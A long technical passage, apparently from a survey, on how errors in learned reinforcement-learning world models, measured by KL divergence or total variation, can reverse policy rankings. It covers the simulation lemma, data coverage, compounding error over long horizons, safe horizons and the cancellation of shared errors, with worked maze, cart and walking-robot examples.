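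*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two state coordinates in which the optimal push $u$ is −0.3 times the first coordinate, $x_1$. Suppose the model wrongly adds a multiple of $0.3x_1+u$ to the second coordinate, which has no memory of earlier steps. The extra term is zero under the optimal controller, and any other push would only add cost, so the controller remains optimal. If the model adds the term to the first coordinate instead, the optimal controller changes, even though the term is still zero under the original one. Liu proves that, if every push has a cost, a model error that is zero under the optimal controller can leave that controller optimal only when the state matrix isn't invertible, meaning that some part of the state has no effect on the next state.

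The values of $K$ that Radji and Maillard compute for their maze are nonzero mainly because of their experimental setup, not the definition of $K$. They add Gaussian noise to both policies, so even the optimal policy strays from its route, and their search can change a wall only by adjusting a whole neural network. A less noisy policy or a more flexible network could lower $K$ without making the simulator any worse.

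### Four weightings of one wall

To compare the weightings, take a simpler version of the wall. The safe route always pays 0.9. The shortcut pays 1 if the robot gets through the wall, which happens with probability 0.001, and otherwise pays nothing. If the model can be wrong only about the wall, the ranking reverses once the modelled probability of getting through reaches 0.9. The divergence of the truth from that model is

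$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{0.9}+0.999\log\frac{0.999}{0.1}=2.29\text{ nats}.$$

With the models in the opposite order it is 5.89 nats. $K$ then depends on the weights as follows:

| What the weights count | $K$ using KL(true‖learned) | $K$ using KL(learned‖true) |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy's visits | 0 | 0 |
| The suboptimal policy's visits | 2.29 | 5.89 |
| Training data, with one transition in 10,000 at the wall | 0.00023 | 0.00059 |
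| The worst state-action pair | 2.29 | 5.89 |

These numbers all measure the same model error. An excess log loss of 0.01 nats is more than forty times the error needed to reverse this ranking, though a model with that loss might sound very accurate. If the training data contain no attempts at the wall, the data-weighted $K$ is zero.

A model whose error is below 2.29 nats at every pair is sure to rank the routes correctly. Limiting the error at the worst pair might therefore be a reasonable requirement in a small maze, but it is unworkable for the cart. The altered model's error at distance $x$ and push $u$ is $\tfrac12(0.1236x+0.2u)^2$ nats, which has no upper limit because $x$ can be arbitrarily large. Any error in $a$ or $b$, however small, makes the worst case infinite. The worst pair may also be one that neither policy would ever visit.

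### What each order counts as a large error

KL(true‖learned) averages over what really happens, and maximum likelihood training reduces it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for an outcome in the data approaches zero, but that the loss doesn't directly penalize giving probability to outcomes that never occur. An invented outcome raises the loss only by taking probability from the real ones. If a model gives an impossible outcome probability $q$ and scales the true probabilities of the others down evenly, the divergence is $-\log(1-q)$. A 10% chance of passing through a solid wall therefore adds only 0.105 nats.

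In the opposite order, an invented outcome costs infinitely much and a missing one is cheap. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that deleting an outcome of probability $p$ costs at least $-\log(1-p)$ when the altered model comes first. Leaving out an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts therefore costs only 0.001 nats, even if the accident destroys the robot. (Many authors call the two orders "forward" and "reverse", but these names are little help here. These two works use "forward" for opposite orders.)

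The order of the two distributions matters most when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and less for a common risk. Suppose a risky route gives a reward of 1, or 0 if the robot falls, and the safe route gives 0.9. The robot falls 20% of the time, but a model that puts the chance at 10% makes the two routes look equally good. The KL divergence is 0.044 nats with the true distribution first and 0.037 with the model's first. Both are small, about a fiftieth of the divergence needed to make the model treat a wall as open.

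When KL is taken over whole runs, the chain rule weights the error at each transition by how often the policy visits it in whichever model comes first. KL(true‖learned) therefore weights errors by where the policy goes in reality, and KL(learned‖true) by where it goes in the simulator, which might include states that are impossible in reality. Radji and Maillard's definition puts the learned model first, so the visits come from that model. Their search procedure keeps that order at each step but simulates the optimal policy in the altered model, so the result is not exactly the divergence between runs in either order. It should be close when the two models are similar, but the measured error could fall if the alterations steer the optimal policy away from the changed transitions.

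The order of the arguments is also why a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the true dynamics lie within $K$ of a learned model. In the original maze, KL(true‖learned) at the faulty wall is only 2.3 nats, but KL(learned‖true) is infinite, because the learned model allows a transition that never happens in the true maze.

Robust planning usually puts the alternative model first in the KL divergence, as in Iyengar's method and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026). The alternatives then can't include any transition that the reference model rules out. If a simulator treats a wall as solid, a robust planner of this kind won't consider the possibility of a gap in it, however large its error budget.

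### Deterministic environments and internal codes

Many simulated environments are deterministic, so each action has one possible result. If there are finitely many states, KL(true‖learned) is then $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to that result. KL(learned‖true) is infinite unless that probability is 1, so an imperfect model cannot meet any finite bound $K$ in this direction.

With continuous positions, the divergence is infinite in both directions if the true outcome is a single point and the model has Gaussian noise, which spreads its probability over a range. The usual remedy is to assume that the true dynamics are noisy too. The Gaussian formula from the bandit problem, $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, then applies, where $d$ is the distance between the means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A 10 cm error in the robot's position gives a divergence of 2 nats if $\sigma$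 is 5 cm, but 50 nats if $\sigma$ is 1 cm. So a large $K$ in a nearly deterministic environment may mostly reflect the choice of $\sigma$.

Learning $\sigma$ from data doesn't always help. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published world model of a four-legged robot and found that its training loss is smallest when the predicted variance is zero. Training therefore shrinks the network's variances toward zero, and a divergence computed from them would grow without limit.

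For models that predict a single next state, error can be measured as a distance instead of a KL divergence. Jiang shows that a small distance error is enough if the value in the model is smooth. If the value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a prediction error of $d$ changes the value of the next state by at most $Ld$. This works well in linear control, where values are quadratic in the state. Walls break the smoothness condition, because two points a few centimetres apart on opposite sides of a wall may be many steps apart.

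Another way to avoid infinite losses is to mix a little of a very broad distribution into the model's predictions. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, do this by having their model jump to a random state with probability 0.001 at each step. This adds at most 0.001 nats to the loss on any transition and bounds the worst losses. For one simulated swimmer, adding the mixture without retraining cut the median loss from 294 nats per dimension to 6.79, even though the model learned nothing new about how the swimmer moves. The broad component accounted for most of the probability density on 98.3% of the transitions.

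Radji and Maillard test a world model that predicts an internal code, and they measure the divergence between predicted codes. They freeze the encoder and decoder during the search, because otherwise the search could produce a confusing model just by distorting the representation. Decoding can merge different codes but can't separate identical ones, so the divergence between predicted codes is at least as large as the divergence between the decoded predictions. Changes that the decoder ignores also count as errors, so $K$ comes out higher than it would on observed states.

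Encoding has the opposite effect. If an encoder leaves out whether a door is locked, a model can be completely wrong about the lock and still have no error in the code. If the encoder maps every state to the same code, every model has zero error in the code.

### What the data must cover

For policy evaluation, the simulation lemma gives a principled choice of weights. This standard result, given by Jiang, expresses the error in a policy's value as an average over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the true environment. The lemma already counts the step into the wall, so what the simulator does once the robot is inside needs no weight of its own. Comparing two policies involves one such average for each, so the model only has to be accurate where at least one of them goes in the true environment.

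The training loss averages over the data instead. Offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed set of recordings, connects the two with a coverage ratio. If $d^{\pi}$ is the policy's occupancy and $d^{D}$ is the share of the data at each pair, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\mathrm{KL}]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}[\mathrm{KL}],\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

In the simplified wall problem, the shortcut policy's only decision is to push against the wall, and one data point in 10,000 records that action. The ratio is therefore 10,000, which is the factor between 0.00023 and 2.29 nats. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same ratio to bound a policy's value error, but also multiplies the model's error at each pair by a factor specific to the policy. Its method assumes that the learner can collect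 new data from the real environment while training the simulator, and this data could lower the ratio.

The training loss determines how demanding this condition is. With maximum likelihood, the data only have to contain the right state-action pairs, which can come from many different runs. Estimating a policy's value by reweighting recorded runs requires whole runs that resemble those the policy would produce. If the recorded robot chose between two directions at random at each step, it would follow a given 15-step route once in 32,768 runs on average. Jiang shows that models trained only to predict future rewards can have this problem too, even in a deterministic environment where no state-action ratio is above 2.

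For continuous controls, the ratio $C$ is often useless. Suppose the cart's data come from the $k=0.618$ controller plus a random push with standard deviation 0.1. The $k=0.5$ controller always stays on the line $u=-0.5x$, which the noisy data almost never hit exactly, so $C$ is infinite. A linear model doesn't need data at every point, however. For such models, *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) replaces $C$ with a ratio that compares how widely the policy and the data spread in each direction. For the cart, this new ratio is about 3, so the model's error under $k=0.5$ is at most about three times its error on the data. Without the random push, it too would be infinite.

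*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses the ratio of a particular model's error where the policy goes to its error on the data, measuring error by total variation. If error is measured by KL instead, the ratio for the altered cart model is 1.9, since its error is 0.00037 nats under $k=0.5$ and 0.0002 nats on the noisy data. Such a ratio can be much smaller than $C$, but calculating it requires the true dynamics, so in practice one has to take the worst case or an average over the models consistent with the data.

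Real data sets often cover good policies much better than bad ones. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) points out that a model learned from human driving is reliable only for the actions that drivers took in each situation, while a policy under test may choose others. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates in world models with those in a conventional simulator. Two of the world models systematically overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions of a policy, which narrowed the gaps between versions. The paper notes that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can stay too optimistic when a policy departs from them. This error is especially harmful to a ranking because it favours the weaker policies.

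Singh's robot is an extreme case because the recordings contain 200 seconds of trotting and no falls. The learned simulators therefore almost never predict a fall, and policies trained inside them exploit this. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still when tested in a physics engine. The average loss on the recordings can't reveal errors in predicting falls because it includes no falls.

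One response is to build the simulator around the policy it will evaluate. *Memphis* (2026) does this for an AI agent that must buy as many lamps as its budget allows, basing the simulated task on a model's own real-world attempt. It warns that an agent from another model family may rely more on details the simulator had to make up. Such a simulator could therefore be accurate enough to score one agent but not to compare it with another.

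Coverage is harder to ensure for planning than for evaluation because nobody knows in advance which policy the planner will choose. An ordinary planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, even if that value is due to a model error. Guarantees for it typically require full coverage, which means a bounded ratio for every policy it might choose. Uehara and Sun avoid this requirement with a pessimistic planner, which considers all the models that fit the data well and chooses the policy whose lowest value across them is highest. If the true dynamics are among the models the algorithm can represent, then with enough data the chosen policy does about as well as any policy that the data cover.

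Suppose the data cover the safe route but contain no attempts at the wall. A model fitted to them could assign any probability to the robot getting through, and an ordinary planner would take the shortcut if that probability exceeded 0.9. A pessimistic planner also considers models in which the wall is solid, so it values the shortcut at zero and takes the safe route without needing any data on the shortcut. The data therefore have to cover the optimal policy's visits when the planner is pessimistic, even though those visits are the wrong weights for ranking two policies in a fixed simulator. The drawback is that if the wall did have a gap, the planner would never use it.

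## How the required error shrinks as the horizon grows

The robot in the maze reaches the faulty wall once per run, so that error does the same damage however long the run lasts, but other errors recur at every step. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward for each step it stays upright and nothing after a fall. Its fast gait earns 1 per step and its slow gait earns 0.9, and neither ever makes it fall. A learned simulator gets the slow gait right but wrongly gives the fast one a 1% chance of falling at each step.

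With $\gamma=0.9$, the fast gait is worth 10 in reality and 9.2 in the simulator. The slow gait is worth 9 in both, so the simulator ranks the gaits correctly. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fast gait is worth 100 in reality but only 50.3 in the simulator. The slow gait is worth 90 in both, so the simulator wrongly ranks it well above the fast gait. The one-step error is the same, but the effective horizon is ten times as long. Errors compound over that horizon because each prediction starts from the state that the previous one produced, so an early mistake affects every later prediction.

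If we had a lower bound on the model error needed to make a suboptimal policy look as good as the optimal one, we could trust the model's ranking of the two whenever its error was below that bound, even without knowing where the model is wrong. The bound has to shrink as the horizon grows, and we want to know how fast.

### A bound for whole runs

Let $D$ be the value gap between two policies under the true dynamics, and suppose that the total reward of a run always lies in an interval of width $R$. A policy's value in the true and learned models then differs by at most $R$ times the total variation distance between its runs in the two. By Pinsker's inequality,

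$$\big|V^{\pi}(P)-V^{\pi}(\widehat P)\big|\le R\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}_{\pi}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\pi}$ is the KL divergence between the policy's runs in the two models. To reverse the ranking, the learned model has to underrate the optimal policy, overrate the suboptimal one, or both, and the two errors must add up to at least $D$. Therefore

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_{\pi_{\text{sub}}}}\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt2\,D}{R}.$$

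Total variation distance is symmetric, so this holds whichever model comes first in the divergence.

Both policies' divergences appear in the bound. A simulator that reproduces the optimal policy's runs perfectly can still reverse the ranking if it mispredicts the other policy's runs, as in the cart example. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a step-by-step version of the same result, in which the true advantage of one policy over another is at least the advantage in the model minus a separate error term for each policy.

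For the two coins, with $D=0.1$ and $R=1$, the bound is nearly exact whether the model is wrong about only one option or equally wrong about both. In the first case, the bound requires 0.02 nats, and the true minimum is 0.0201 or 0.0204, depending on which option the model gets wrong. In the second, it requires 0.005 nats for each option.

In the maze, the good route's divergence is zero, so a reversal requires the bad route's divergence to be at least $2D^2/R^2$. With $D=0.082$ and $R=1$, this bound is 0.014 nats, far below the 0.93 nats that a reversal actually takes. Most of the gap arises because $R=1$ is too large. The bad route can earn only 0.778 or 0.914, so $R$ should be the difference, 0.136, which raises the bound to 0.73 nats.

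The chain rule brings in the horizon. If a run has $T$ steps and the model's error is at most $\kappa$ nats at every transition, the divergence between runs is at most $T\kappa$. Substituting this for both policies gives

$$\kappa\ge\frac{D^2}{2TR^2}.$$

When the only reward comes at the end of the run, $R$ stays fixed and the required error falls as $1/T$. When every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$, and the required error falls as $1/T^2$ if the gap $D$ is fixed. In practice the gap often grows with the length of the run, as it does for the two gaits. If $D$ is a fixed fraction of $T$, the required error again falls as $1/T$.

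### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning theory usually derives this kind of bound differently. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) asked how often an agent must visit a state before it can plan with its own estimates of what happens there. They proved what they called the simulation lemma, which states that, with $N$ states, $T$ steps and a maximum total reward of $G$, errors of order $(\varepsilon/NTG)^2$ in each transition probability keep a policy's estimated value within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Their proof sets aside runs that include a very unlikely transition, because they contribute little to the value, and shows that every other run has nearly the same probability in the true and estimated models.

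The modern version replaces the error in each probability with the error in each whole distribution, which removes the number of states from the bound. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and learned predictions at any state-action pair. Fix a policy, and write $V(s)$ and $\widehat V(s)$ for its value from state $s$ in the true and learned models. The immediate reward is the same in both, so it cancels:

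$$V(s)-\widehat V(s)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\widehat P}[\widehat V(s')]\Big).$$

Now add and subtract $\mathbb{E}_{\widehat P}[V(s')]$, the true value averaged over the learned model's predictions:

$$V(s)-\widehat V(s)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\widehat P}[V(s')]\Big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\widehat P}\big[V(s')-\widehat V(s')\big].$$

The first bracket contains the new error made at this step. It compares the averages of one function under two distributions, and that function lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bracket is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining term is the error carried over from later steps. If $M$ is the largest value error at any state, this term is at most $\gamma M$. So

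$$M\le\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}+\gamma M,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because a single mistake can lose all the remaining reward, and the other because a new mistake can occur at every step.

A reversal needs the two policies' value errors to add up to $D$, so $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2\ge D$. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence at the worst transition is at least $2\delta^2$, and therefore

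$$\max_{s,a}\mathrm{KL}\;\ge\;\frac{D^2(1-\gamma)^4}{2\gamma^2}.$$

For a fixed gap, making the horizon ten times as long cuts this bound by a factor of about 10,000. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the lemma to models that also predict rewards and to policies that depend on earlier steps.

### Why errors can't grow without limit

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the simulation lemma bounds the value error only at 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the proof, which counts another 5% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total reaches 100% after 20 steps and keeps growing.

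They track the overlap between the two models' state distributions instead. The overlap is one minus the total variation distance. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of it, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ is left after $t$ steps, and the expected reward at that step can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

$$\big|V-\widehat V\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}=\frac{H(H-1)\,\delta}{1+(H-1)\,\delta},$$

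where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. The numerator is the old bound. The denominator keeps the error below $H$, and for $\delta=0.05$ the bound falls from 495 to 83.

Nobody can improve on the new bound without further assumptions, because the walking robot attains it. With a 1% chance of falling, the old bound is 99 and the new one is 49.7, exactly the value the fast gait loses in the simulator. Lobel and Parr's example has the same structure. They interpret the model error as acting like a lower discount factor, since it adds another way for the rewards to stop.

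For ranking policies, the gain is smaller than one would expect from these numbers. A reversal requires a value error of at least $D/2$ on at least one of the policies, and $D/2$ is at most half the maximum value. Solving for $\delta$ shows that, in this range, the new formula at most doubles the total variation distance required for a reversal, and so at most quadruples the bound on the KL divergence. When $\delta$ is very small, the two formulas agree almost exactly.

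### Adding up divergences

Adding up KL divergences and converting to total variation only at the end gives a larger improvement. For example, suppose a model puts the chance of heads for a fair coin at 0.51. Over 100 tosses, the expected number of heads differs by only 1, while its standard deviation is about 5, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.08. The KL divergence of 100 tosses is 0.02 nats, from which Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.1. Adding the total variation distance of 0.01 for each toss gives a bound of 1, the distance at which the coin and the model could be told apart with certainty.

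The same argument applies to a world model. If every transition has a divergence of at most $\kappa$, the state distributions after $t$ steps differ by at most $\sqrt{t\kappa/2}$ in total variation. Discounting and summing gives a value error of at most $H\sqrt{(H-1)\kappa/2}$, so a reversal needs

$$\kappa\ge\frac{D^2(1-\gamma)^3}{2\gamma}.$$

This bound has one fewer power of $1-\gamma$ than the simulation lemma's and is stronger whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The table compares the two bounds for the two gaits, whose value gap is always a tenth of the maximum. The last column gives the smallest error that actually reverses the ranking if the model can be wrong only about the fast gait's risk of falling. It uses KL(true‖learned).

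| Effective horizon | Value gap | Simulation lemma (millionths of a nat) | Adding divergences (millionths of a nat) | Actual error needed (millionths of a nat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 62 | 560 | 12,400 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.51 | 51 | 1,120 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0050 | 5.0 | 111 |

The middle bound and the actual error both shrink about tenfold in each row, while the simulation lemma's bound shrinks about a hundredfold. The actual error is still about twenty times the middle bound, the better of the two, because the fast gait never causes a fall in reality, and a model needs a large divergence to add a risk that doesn't exist. The same is true of the option whose reward never varies.

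A small change to an existing risk comes much closer to the bound. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but the chance in the simulator is 0.9%. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fast gait's value is 50.3 in reality and 52.9 in the simulator. The divergence at each step is 0.000054 nats. Adding divergences gives a bound of 5.2 on the value error, about twice the actual error of 2.6, while the simulation lemma combined with Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 51. So the third power of $1-\gamma$ can't be improved much without assuming more about the environment.

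### The safe horizon

All of these bounds depend on the value gap, and a tiny error is enough to reverse a near tie. Someone choosing between two almost equally good policies may not care which one wins. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore asks when two models can disagree by a meaningful amount. It calls a pair of models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some policy A beats policy B by more than $\varepsilon$ in one model, and B beats A by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other. This is stricter than a ranking reversal, which needs only a tie in the second model. (The paper needs the relaxed definition because it also proves that reversals of some size are unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough.)

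If A and B satisfy this condition, their value errors add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them is larger than $\varepsilon$. Lobel and Parr's formula limits how large a value error can be. Setting it equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the effective horizon gives a limit, which the paper calls the safe horizon, of

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}+1+\varepsilon\right)\text{ steps}.$$

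Up to this horizon, no two policies of any kind can be $\varepsilon$-exploitable. With $\varepsilon=1$ (a value error equal to one step's full reward) and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps. The paper's simpler rule, that an effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ is safe, gives limits of 10 and 100 for these two cases. Doubling the horizon therefore requires cutting the total variation distance to about a quarter.

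Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01 at every transition only when the KL divergence there is at most 0.0002 nats. For a distance of 0.0001, the limit is 0.00000002 nats. These limits are very strict, partly because the conversion is lossy. Adding the divergences along the run instead shows that 0.0002 nats per transition is safe up to a horizon of almost 22, and 0.00000002 nats up to 464.

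The paper's proof that its formula is tight holds only for total variation. Its example amounts to two gaits and two models. In each model, one gait never causes a fall and the other causes one with probability $\delta$, but the gaits are swapped between the models. Each model gives zero probability to a fall that is possible in the other, so the worst-case KL divergence is infinite in both directions. The example therefore doesn't apply to models with a small KL divergence at every transition.

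A horizon longer than the safe one makes a large reversal possible but not certain. The paper compares several pairs of models for an environment with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In one pair, the second model mixes 30% pure chance into every transition. The total variation distance is 0.14, which gives a safe horizon of only 3.7 steps at $\varepsilon=1$. Yet both models rank all policies in the tested family the same way, because the added randomness weakens the effects of good and bad actions alike. In another pair, with a distance of 0.81, the models do disagree, but by at most 0.66 in each direction, compared with a bound of 8.79.

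Zhu and colleagues prove that the size of a model's error doesn't by itself determine whether a suboptimal policy looks as good as the optimal one. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two policies with nearly equal values. A model can also have the largest possible transition error, a total variation distance of 1, and still give every policy its exact value when the states it confuses have the same future reward. Errors that two policies share can also cancel when the policies are compared.

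### When errors compound less

For a worst case to occur, the policy has to meet the largest error at every step, the errors have to push its value in the same direction, and each has to put the entire remaining reward at stake. The simulation lemma has an exact form, which Jiang uses, that shows how much each of these assumptions matters:

$$V^{\pi}(P)-V^{\pi}(\widehat P)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{P}[\widehat V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\widehat P}[\widehat V(s')]\Big].$$

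The outer average uses the policy's occupancy in the true environment, so errors in states the policy rarely visits have little effect. The inner difference depends on how much the next states differ in value. Suppose the walking robot can get up after a fall and loses only five steps' worth of reward. Then state values differ by at most 5, and with $\gamma=0.99$ a 1% error in the chance of falling changes the policy's value by at most about 5, instead of 49.7. The error in value now grows in proportion to the horizon rather than its square.

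The required error also depends on how much the total reward varies. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses the fact that the variance of the total reward is the sum of the variances in value introduced by successive transitions. If that variance is small, most transitions can't contribute much to it, however many there are. For small errors, roughly twice the standard deviation of the total reward then replaces the width $R$ in the bound for whole runs, and it may be far smaller than $R$.

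Jiang argues that model-based methods only partly deserve their reputation for severe compounding of errors. As a fraction of the maximum value, the error in the formula above grows linearly with the horizon, which is generally the best possible rate with data on single transitions. In planning, the error often grows quadratically for popular methods that learn values without a model. Jiang attributes the poor results of model-based methods in practice to training that minimises a distance between states instead of a KL divergence.

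Distances can also grow much faster. If the true dynamics multiply the distance between two states by at most $L$ per step, and the model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ each time, *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that after $k$ steps the prediction is off by at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

With an error of 1 mm per step, this allows the error to reach 10 cm after 100 steps if $L=1$, but 138 metres if $L=1.1$. If $L=0.9$, the error never exceeds 1 cm. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that values of $L$ above 1 are the norm in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects.

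Exponential growth in distance need not ruin a policy's estimated value, because the same dynamics also amplify random noise. Take a system with $L=1.1$ that receives random pushes with a standard deviation of 10 cm at each step. After 100 steps, the model's 1 mm errors have put its average prediction 138 metres off, but the noise has spread the possible positions over about 3 km. The predicted and true distributions are therefore almost identical, with a total variation distance of about 0.02. If the pushes were only 1 mm, the spread would be 30 metres, and the two distributions would barely overlap. The KL divergence per step is 0.00005 nats with the large pushes and 0.5 nats with the small ones, so it differs between the two cases from the first step.

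Errors that do affect a policy's value can still build up slowly while barely changing one-step predictions. Du and Chen point out that a small error in how strongly a system's next state depends on its current one has a much larger effect on the system's long-run spread than on its one-step predictions. If the true rule is $x'=0.99x+\text{noise}$ and the model's coefficient is 0.991, the divergence is about 0.000025 nats per step, but the long-run variance is 11% too high. A policy penalized by $x^2$ would look 11% worse than it is.

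One model is designed to keep its long-run distribution fixed whatever it learns. On twelve simulated control tasks, all of its rollouts survived for 100,000 steps, while some rollouts from each of four alternatives did not. But an ordinary Gaussian model was more accurate at ten steps. In a separate planning test over 500 steps, the stable model scored 0.242 worse than an oracle, and the Gaussian one only 0.001 worse. A model can therefore remain plausible for a very long time without being good at comparing actions.

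Other designs try to slow the growth of errors directly. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a world model for quadrotor drones, predicts an internal code instead of the drone's physical state. To isolate compounding, the paper divides the model's error when it runs on its own predictions by its error when it receives the real state at each step. At long horizons, this ratio was lower for the internal code than for direct state prediction. *Beyond Myopic World Models* instead trains a model to predict the state many steps ahead in one jump. This avoids feeding predictions back in, but the paper acknowledges that it shifts the difficulty to learning the longer jump. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

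### Planning over a shorter horizon

If the tolerable error shrinks with the horizon, someone with a poor model can compensate by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this trade-off for a planner that estimates transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each state-action pair and then acts as if they were correct. The planner uses an effective horizon $H$, but its performance counts over the true horizon $H_{\text{eval}}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value it gives up relative to the optimal policy is, with probability at least $1-p$, no more than

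$$(H_{\text{eval}}-H)+2H^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_H|}{p}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_H|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon $H$ under some transition probabilities. Ignoring later rewards loses at most one unit of reward for each step cut from the horizon. The loss from model error can grow as $H^2$, as in the simulation lemma, so shortening a long horizon can reduce the total loss. If $|\Pi_H|$ stays fixed, the best horizon in this formula grows as $\sqrt n$.

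A shorter horizon also reduces the number of policies that could be optimal. With $\gamma=0$, only the immediate reward matters, and usually one policy is optimal whatever the transitions are. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, almost any policy could be optimal under some transitions. A planner with little data can then more easily pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its training data.

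They tested the prediction on 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. With between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, the best discount factor for planning averaged less than about 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps, and it rose with more data. The theoretical bound is much too pessimistic to choose such a horizon directly. With $p=0.05$, using the bound to choose even a ten-step horizon would require about 11,000 samples of each state-action pair. But cross-validation, which plans with one part of the data and scores the resulting policy on another, came close to the best fixed discount factor at every data size.

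The improvement is an average over environments like these, where errors are spread across all the transitions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that when a planner cuts its rollouts short, what happens after the cutoff can still determine whether the decision was safe. A short horizon would make matters worse in the faulty maze, because a planner that looks 12 steps ahead would find the reward at the end of the false 9-step path but not the one at the end of the real 15-step route.

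## When errors cancel, and how well learned simulators rank policies

Suppose a simulator wrongly gives both of the walking robot's gaits, not just the fast one, a 1% chance of falling at each step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fast gait is worth 50.3 in the simulator instead of its true 100, and the slow gait is worth 45.2 instead of 90. Both values are about half what they should be, but the ranking is still correct. The KL divergence of the truth from the model is 0.010 nats per step, about nine times the divergence that reverses the ranking when the error affects only the fast gait.

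A bound that adds the two policies' value errors doesn't account for cancellation. The errors are 49.7 and 44.8, and their sum of 94.5 is far larger than the true value gap of 10, so the bound can't rule out a reversal. But the simulator underestimates the value of both gaits, so most of the error cancels when we subtract one value from the other, leaving 4.9.

### The error in a value gap

Ariq and Ahmad work out exactly how much disappears. Let a policy's residual at a state-action pair be the amount by which the model underrates what comes next:

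$$b^{\pi}(s,a)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\widehat V^{\pi}(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\widehat P}[\widehat V^{\pi}(s')]\Big),$$

where $\widehat V^{\pi}$ is the policy's value in the model. (If the model also learns the reward, the residual includes the reward error $r-\widehat r$.) By the exact form of the simulation lemma, the error in a policy's value is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its average residual under its real occupancy. Writing this down for two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$ and subtracting gives

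$$\big[V^{\pi}(P)-V^{\mu}(P)\big]-\big[V^{\pi}(\widehat P)-V^{\mu}(\widehat P)\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[b^{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mu}}[b^{\mu}]\Big).$$

The left side is the true value gap minus the model's gap, and it depends only on the difference between the two average residuals. For the gaits, the residuals are 0.497 and 0.448 at every step, so the model's gap is off by $100\times0.050$, or 4.97, and is 5.03 instead of 10. If the simulator is wrong only about the fast gait, the residuals are 0.497 and 0, the model's gap is off by 49.7, and the ranking reverses.

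To separate the shared error from the rest, pick any function $c(s,a)$ to stand for it, then add and subtract it on the right side. The triangle inequality shows that the error in the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}|b^{\pi}-c|+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mu}}|b^{\mu}-c|+\big|\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mu}}[c]\big|\Big).$$

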